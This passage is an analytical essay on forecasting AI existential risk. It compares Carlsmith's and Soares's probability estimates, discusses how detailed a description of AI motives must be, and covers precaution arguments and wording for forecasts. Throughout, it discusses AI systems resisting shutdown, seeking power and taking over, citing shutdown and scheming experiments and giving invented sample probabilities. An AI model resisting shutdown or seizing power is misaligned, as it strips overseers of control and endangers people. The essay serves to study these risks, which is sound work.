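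Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he uses a shorter version of the argument with three premises: people will be able to build the systems, safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive, and unsafe ones will disempower humanity.

| | Systems possible by 2070 | Safe ones much harder to build | Unsafe ones disempower humanity | Result |
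|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 35% | 20% | About 5% |
| Soares | 85% | 95% | 95% | About 77% |

Soares suspects that even 77% is too low, partly because he hasn't fully corrected for the *multi-stage fallacy*, the tendency to get too low a probability by multiplying many steps. People are often reluctant to give any premise more than about 90%. Three premises at 90% give 73%, but ten give only 35%, so a forecaster can make almost any conclusion look unlikely by splitting it into enough premises.

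Carlsmith had already warned about this and two related mistakes. One is failing to imagine fully what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. For example, if safe systems really are much harder to build, costly failures after deployment become more likely. Suppose the probability of such failures should be 65% in that world. A forecaster who uses 30%, because the failures seemed unlikely at the outset, will get a final probability less than half as high as it should be. The other mistake is forgetting that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. In the formula for flawed arguments, this possibility is part of P(*X* | not *A*).

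Carlsmith replies that using fewer premises can hide how many things have to go wrong, and that some outcomes do require many conditions. He tried to reduce the bias by also writing the argument in terms of how catastrophe might be avoided and by shortening it, and he found these checks somewhat helpful.

The bias can't explain most of Carlsmith's disagreement with Soares, because in the table they use the same three premises. The disagreement also can't be mainly about timing. Carlsmith's result would rise only to 6% if he used Soares's 85% for the first premise, and Soares's would still be 59% if he used Carlsmith's 65%. They disagree mainly about how hard it is to build safe systems and how much harm unsafe ones would do.

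Part of that disagreement is about motivation. Soares thinks that any AI able to design a working machine for a new purpose must in some sense be planning towards a goal. Carlsmith asks whether this planning would also lead the AI to seek power. He gives the example of squirrels, which hide nuts for the winter but may not do other things that would help them survive. An AI might similarly design advanced machines without looking for every other means to its goal. Soares agrees that such an AI would be extremely valuable, but he doesn't expect it to be possible.

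Splitting up the forecast has led to a question researchers could study: do systems that solve new engineering problems also start looking for means outside their assigned task? An answer would be more useful than another argument about whether the final figure should be 5% or 77%.

### How detailed a description of motives must be

Psychologists face a similar problem when they explain human behaviour. For example, they say people explore because of a need for competence, a basic motivation to master their environment. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, object that this treats the need as a black box. The explanation names a cause but doesn't explain what the cause is or how it produces exploration. Because it sounds complete, researchers may stop looking for a fuller explanation.

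Murayama and Jach propose studying the mental processes that turn what a person perceives and remembers into action. They see a motive such as the need for competence as a pattern that people recognise and name in their own experience and behaviour, not as something that starts those processes.

The same criticism applies to saying that an AI resists shutdown because it has a survival drive. That explanation doesn't distinguish between an AI that values survival for its own sake, one that needs to stay on to finish a task, and one that is playing a character who fears death. We would make different predictions about whether each would resist shutdown after the task is done.

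A motive can be useful for prediction even when we treat it as a black box. Murayama and Jach accept that if people have a need for competence, we can predict that they will seek knowledge in ways researchers hadn't yet observed. They also accept that such an explanation isn't necessarily circular. In replies published alongside their article, some psychologists defended higher-level motives as real causes needed to explain behaviour.

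How much a forecaster needs to know about an AI's motivation depends on how far the prediction goes beyond what researchers have observed. If an AI has resisted shutdown during a hundred different jobs, we can reasonably expect it to resist during the next similar job, even if we don't know why. But to predict what it will do after its training, abilities and opportunities have all changed, we need some idea of what caused the resistance, because the pattern may not continue.

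That account doesn't have to describe every part of the network. Brown and Young modeled how their maze agents came to value one object over another, but left out almost everything else about the networks. A forecaster who only called the agents "shape-lovers" could have said less about how a new stage of training would change them.

Vague motives also make experiments harder to interpret. Murayama and Jach describe a researcher who wants to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves exam results. The researcher might try to hold self-esteem constant, but self-esteem may be part of what it means to satisfy that need. Holding it constant would then remove some of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

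Research on shutdown has the same problem. Gemini complied with shutdown once its task was done, which was evidence against a wish to survive for its own sake. But if "survival motive" includes wanting to stay on as a means to something else, letting the AI finish its task first removes part of what researchers are trying to measure. They should decide which meaning they intend before running the experiment.

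A description of an AI's motives is detailed enough for a forecast if no plausible missing detail would change the forecast much. Knowing that an AI wants to finish its task may be enough to predict that it will try again after a program crashes, but not that it will break into another company's computers, because that also depends on how much it minds breaking the rules and how likely it thinks it is to succeed.

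### Deciding what to do

People sometimes have to act before they can make a confident forecast. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less evidence we should need before taking a warning seriously. Its main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned NASA before the fatal launch in 1986, although they had no large statistical trials to rely on. Managers often have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities, based partly on expert judgement, because doing nothing also has consequences.

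Thorstad puts more weight on the quality of the argument. He thinks so much concern about AI risk needs a correspondingly strong argument, especially since the same money and attention could go to poverty, global health or climate change. As examples of this concern, he cites the British government's 2023 summit on AI risk, a California bill on catastrophic risks, and more than $600 million that went to a single organisation working on such risks.

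In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, Thorstad thinks that strong and initially implausible claims need extensive argument before we give them even a probability like 1%. He objects to a common way of avoiding this demand, which he calls the "nontrivial probability gambit". Someone who can't show that a disaster is likely may say that it surely has at least a 1% chance, and that this is enough when the stakes are so high.

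Thorstad objects that people can claim substantial probabilities of an AI disaster without enough evidence. This is a serious problem for one part of the case for precaution. Critics of that case say that if tiny probabilities matter, anyone could demand almost anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Citing those claims doesn't answer Thorstad, because he questions the evidence behind them. A supporter of precaution has to explain where the numbers come from, as Carlsmith does for each of his premises.

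The lack of a strong argument that a superintelligence would be dangerous doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to do so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, so the two possibilities cancel out. Writers on AI have described how a system might come to want power and what it could do to get it, so we can't assume that the reasons for and against caution cancel out in the same way.

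How much evidence a policy needs depends on what it costs and how much it would help. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of damage and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the catastrophe has probability *p*, the measure prevents 100*p* units of damage on average. A measure that costs 1 unit is worthwhile if *p* is above 1%, and one that costs 20 units is worthwhile if *p* is above 20%. Someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5% should support only the cheaper measure, while someone who accepts the 39% from the earlier example should support both. They could therefore agree on the cheaper measure without settling their disagreement about motives.

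The calculation becomes less useful as the stakes grow. If the loss were a million units, even the expensive measure would be worthwhile at a probability of 0.02%, and nobody can estimate the risk from superintelligence that precisely. Thorstad's demand for evidence matters most here, because someone could justify almost any expense by making up a small probability.

A safety measure can also fail or backfire if it depends on the wrong model of motivation. Removing obvious reward-seekers, for instance, might leave the cautious ones that Redwood Research warned about. Limiting an AI's access to other computers would help whether it wants reward, acts on habit or plays a hostile character, as long as it can't get round the limits. When we know little about an AI's motives, we have more reason to choose measures that would help whichever of several motives it has.

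### How published papers state their forecasts

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined how academics argue about AI and existential risk in their papers. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases and found 233 items. After removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit their criteria, they had 81 left. At least two of the three read each paper.

One review of papers about future AI found that calculations of probabilities and dates were very common, but almost none of the papers discussed the chips, investment, institutions and political decisions that AI development depends on. Many writers also attributed consciousness, awareness or autonomy to future AI without showing how it would acquire them. One paper, for instance, stipulates that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality".

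That claim leaves out most of what a forecaster needs to explain. An AI could know that it might be switched off and still be indifferent to it. It could also have Bostrom's reason to resist without being conscious. A forecaster who predicts resistance should explain why the AI would care about staying on, and mention consciousness only if the argument depends on it.

Bareis and colleagues warn that precise-looking numbers can make speculation seem objective. This criticism applies less to Carlsmith's report than to a bare estimate, because he gives a reason for each number and describes how unstable his opinions are. Refusing to give numbers can also hide disagreement, since two people can both say "significant risk" when one means 2% and the other means 60%.

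Neglecting material conditions also affects forecasts about motives. Whether an AI would gain by seizing power depends partly on who controls the computers it runs on and whether rivals of similar ability could stop it. Bostrom made a similar point with his example of an AI that only wants to calculate pi.

In their review, Bareis and colleagues don't count how many of the 81 papers make each mistake, so we can't tell exactly how common each one is. They included only papers in the two databases, but much of the debate about AI motives has taken place in reports, books and online essays. Their search ended before most of the experiments on shutdown, blackmail and scheming in language models.

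The review concludes that the predicted disasters are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. This goes further than its evidence. It shows that many papers rely on weak or unstated assumptions, which is a good reason to give those papers less weight. But disaster could still happen for reasons those papers didn't establish, and the review doesn't estimate how likely that is.

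### Choosing the wording

A forecaster can rewrite a prediction until it claims no more than the evidence supports. For example, if the only support for "A superintelligence will resist being switched off" is Bostrom's argument that staying on is useful for achieving many goals, the forecaster needs to add an "if" clause stating the goals, beliefs and priorities the argument assumes. To say "probably" instead, the forecaster has to estimate how likely those conditions are in the kind of system developers will build.

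Someone who knows nothing about an AI's training can still calculate a probability by assuming that its goals are random. The wording of the prediction should include that assumption, for example "Seven out of ten randomly chosen goals in our model favour resistance." Leaving out "randomly chosen" and "in our model" would turn a result about a mathematical model into an unsupported claim about a real system.

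A forecast of catastrophe needs the most explanation because it also depends on what the AI would sacrifice and whether anyone could stop it. The last sample in the table uses the formula for flawed arguments to combine one main way catastrophe could happen with all other cases. A 15% chance of dangerous motives, multiplied by a 60% chance of a successful takeover given those motives, gives 9%. A 1% chance of catastrophe in the other 85% of cases brings the total to about 10%. All the numbers in the samples are invented.

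| Strength of prediction | Least that the forecaster must specify | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| It could happen | One coherent description of an agent that would do it | "A superintelligence could resist being switched off." |
| It would happen under stated conditions | The goals, beliefs and priorities that lead to the behaviour | "If it cares more about finishing its project than about obeying, and expects resistance to work, it would resist shutdown until the project is done." |
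| It will probably happen, or has a stated chance of happening | How training is likely to produce the relevant motives, or measurements of them and a reason to expect them to last | "If developers train it as they train today's agents, we put the chance that it resists a clear shutdown order at 30%. Our account of training may be wrong, so the figure could be anywhere from 10% to 60%." |
| It will happen to a catastrophic degree, or has a stated chance of doing so | The likely motives, how much weight they give to people, what the system could gain, and what could stop it | "We put the chance that it permanently disempowers humanity at about 10%. We think training has a 15% chance of giving it open-ended goals and little concern for people, and that it would then have a 60% chance of taking over. We allow 1% for all other cases." |
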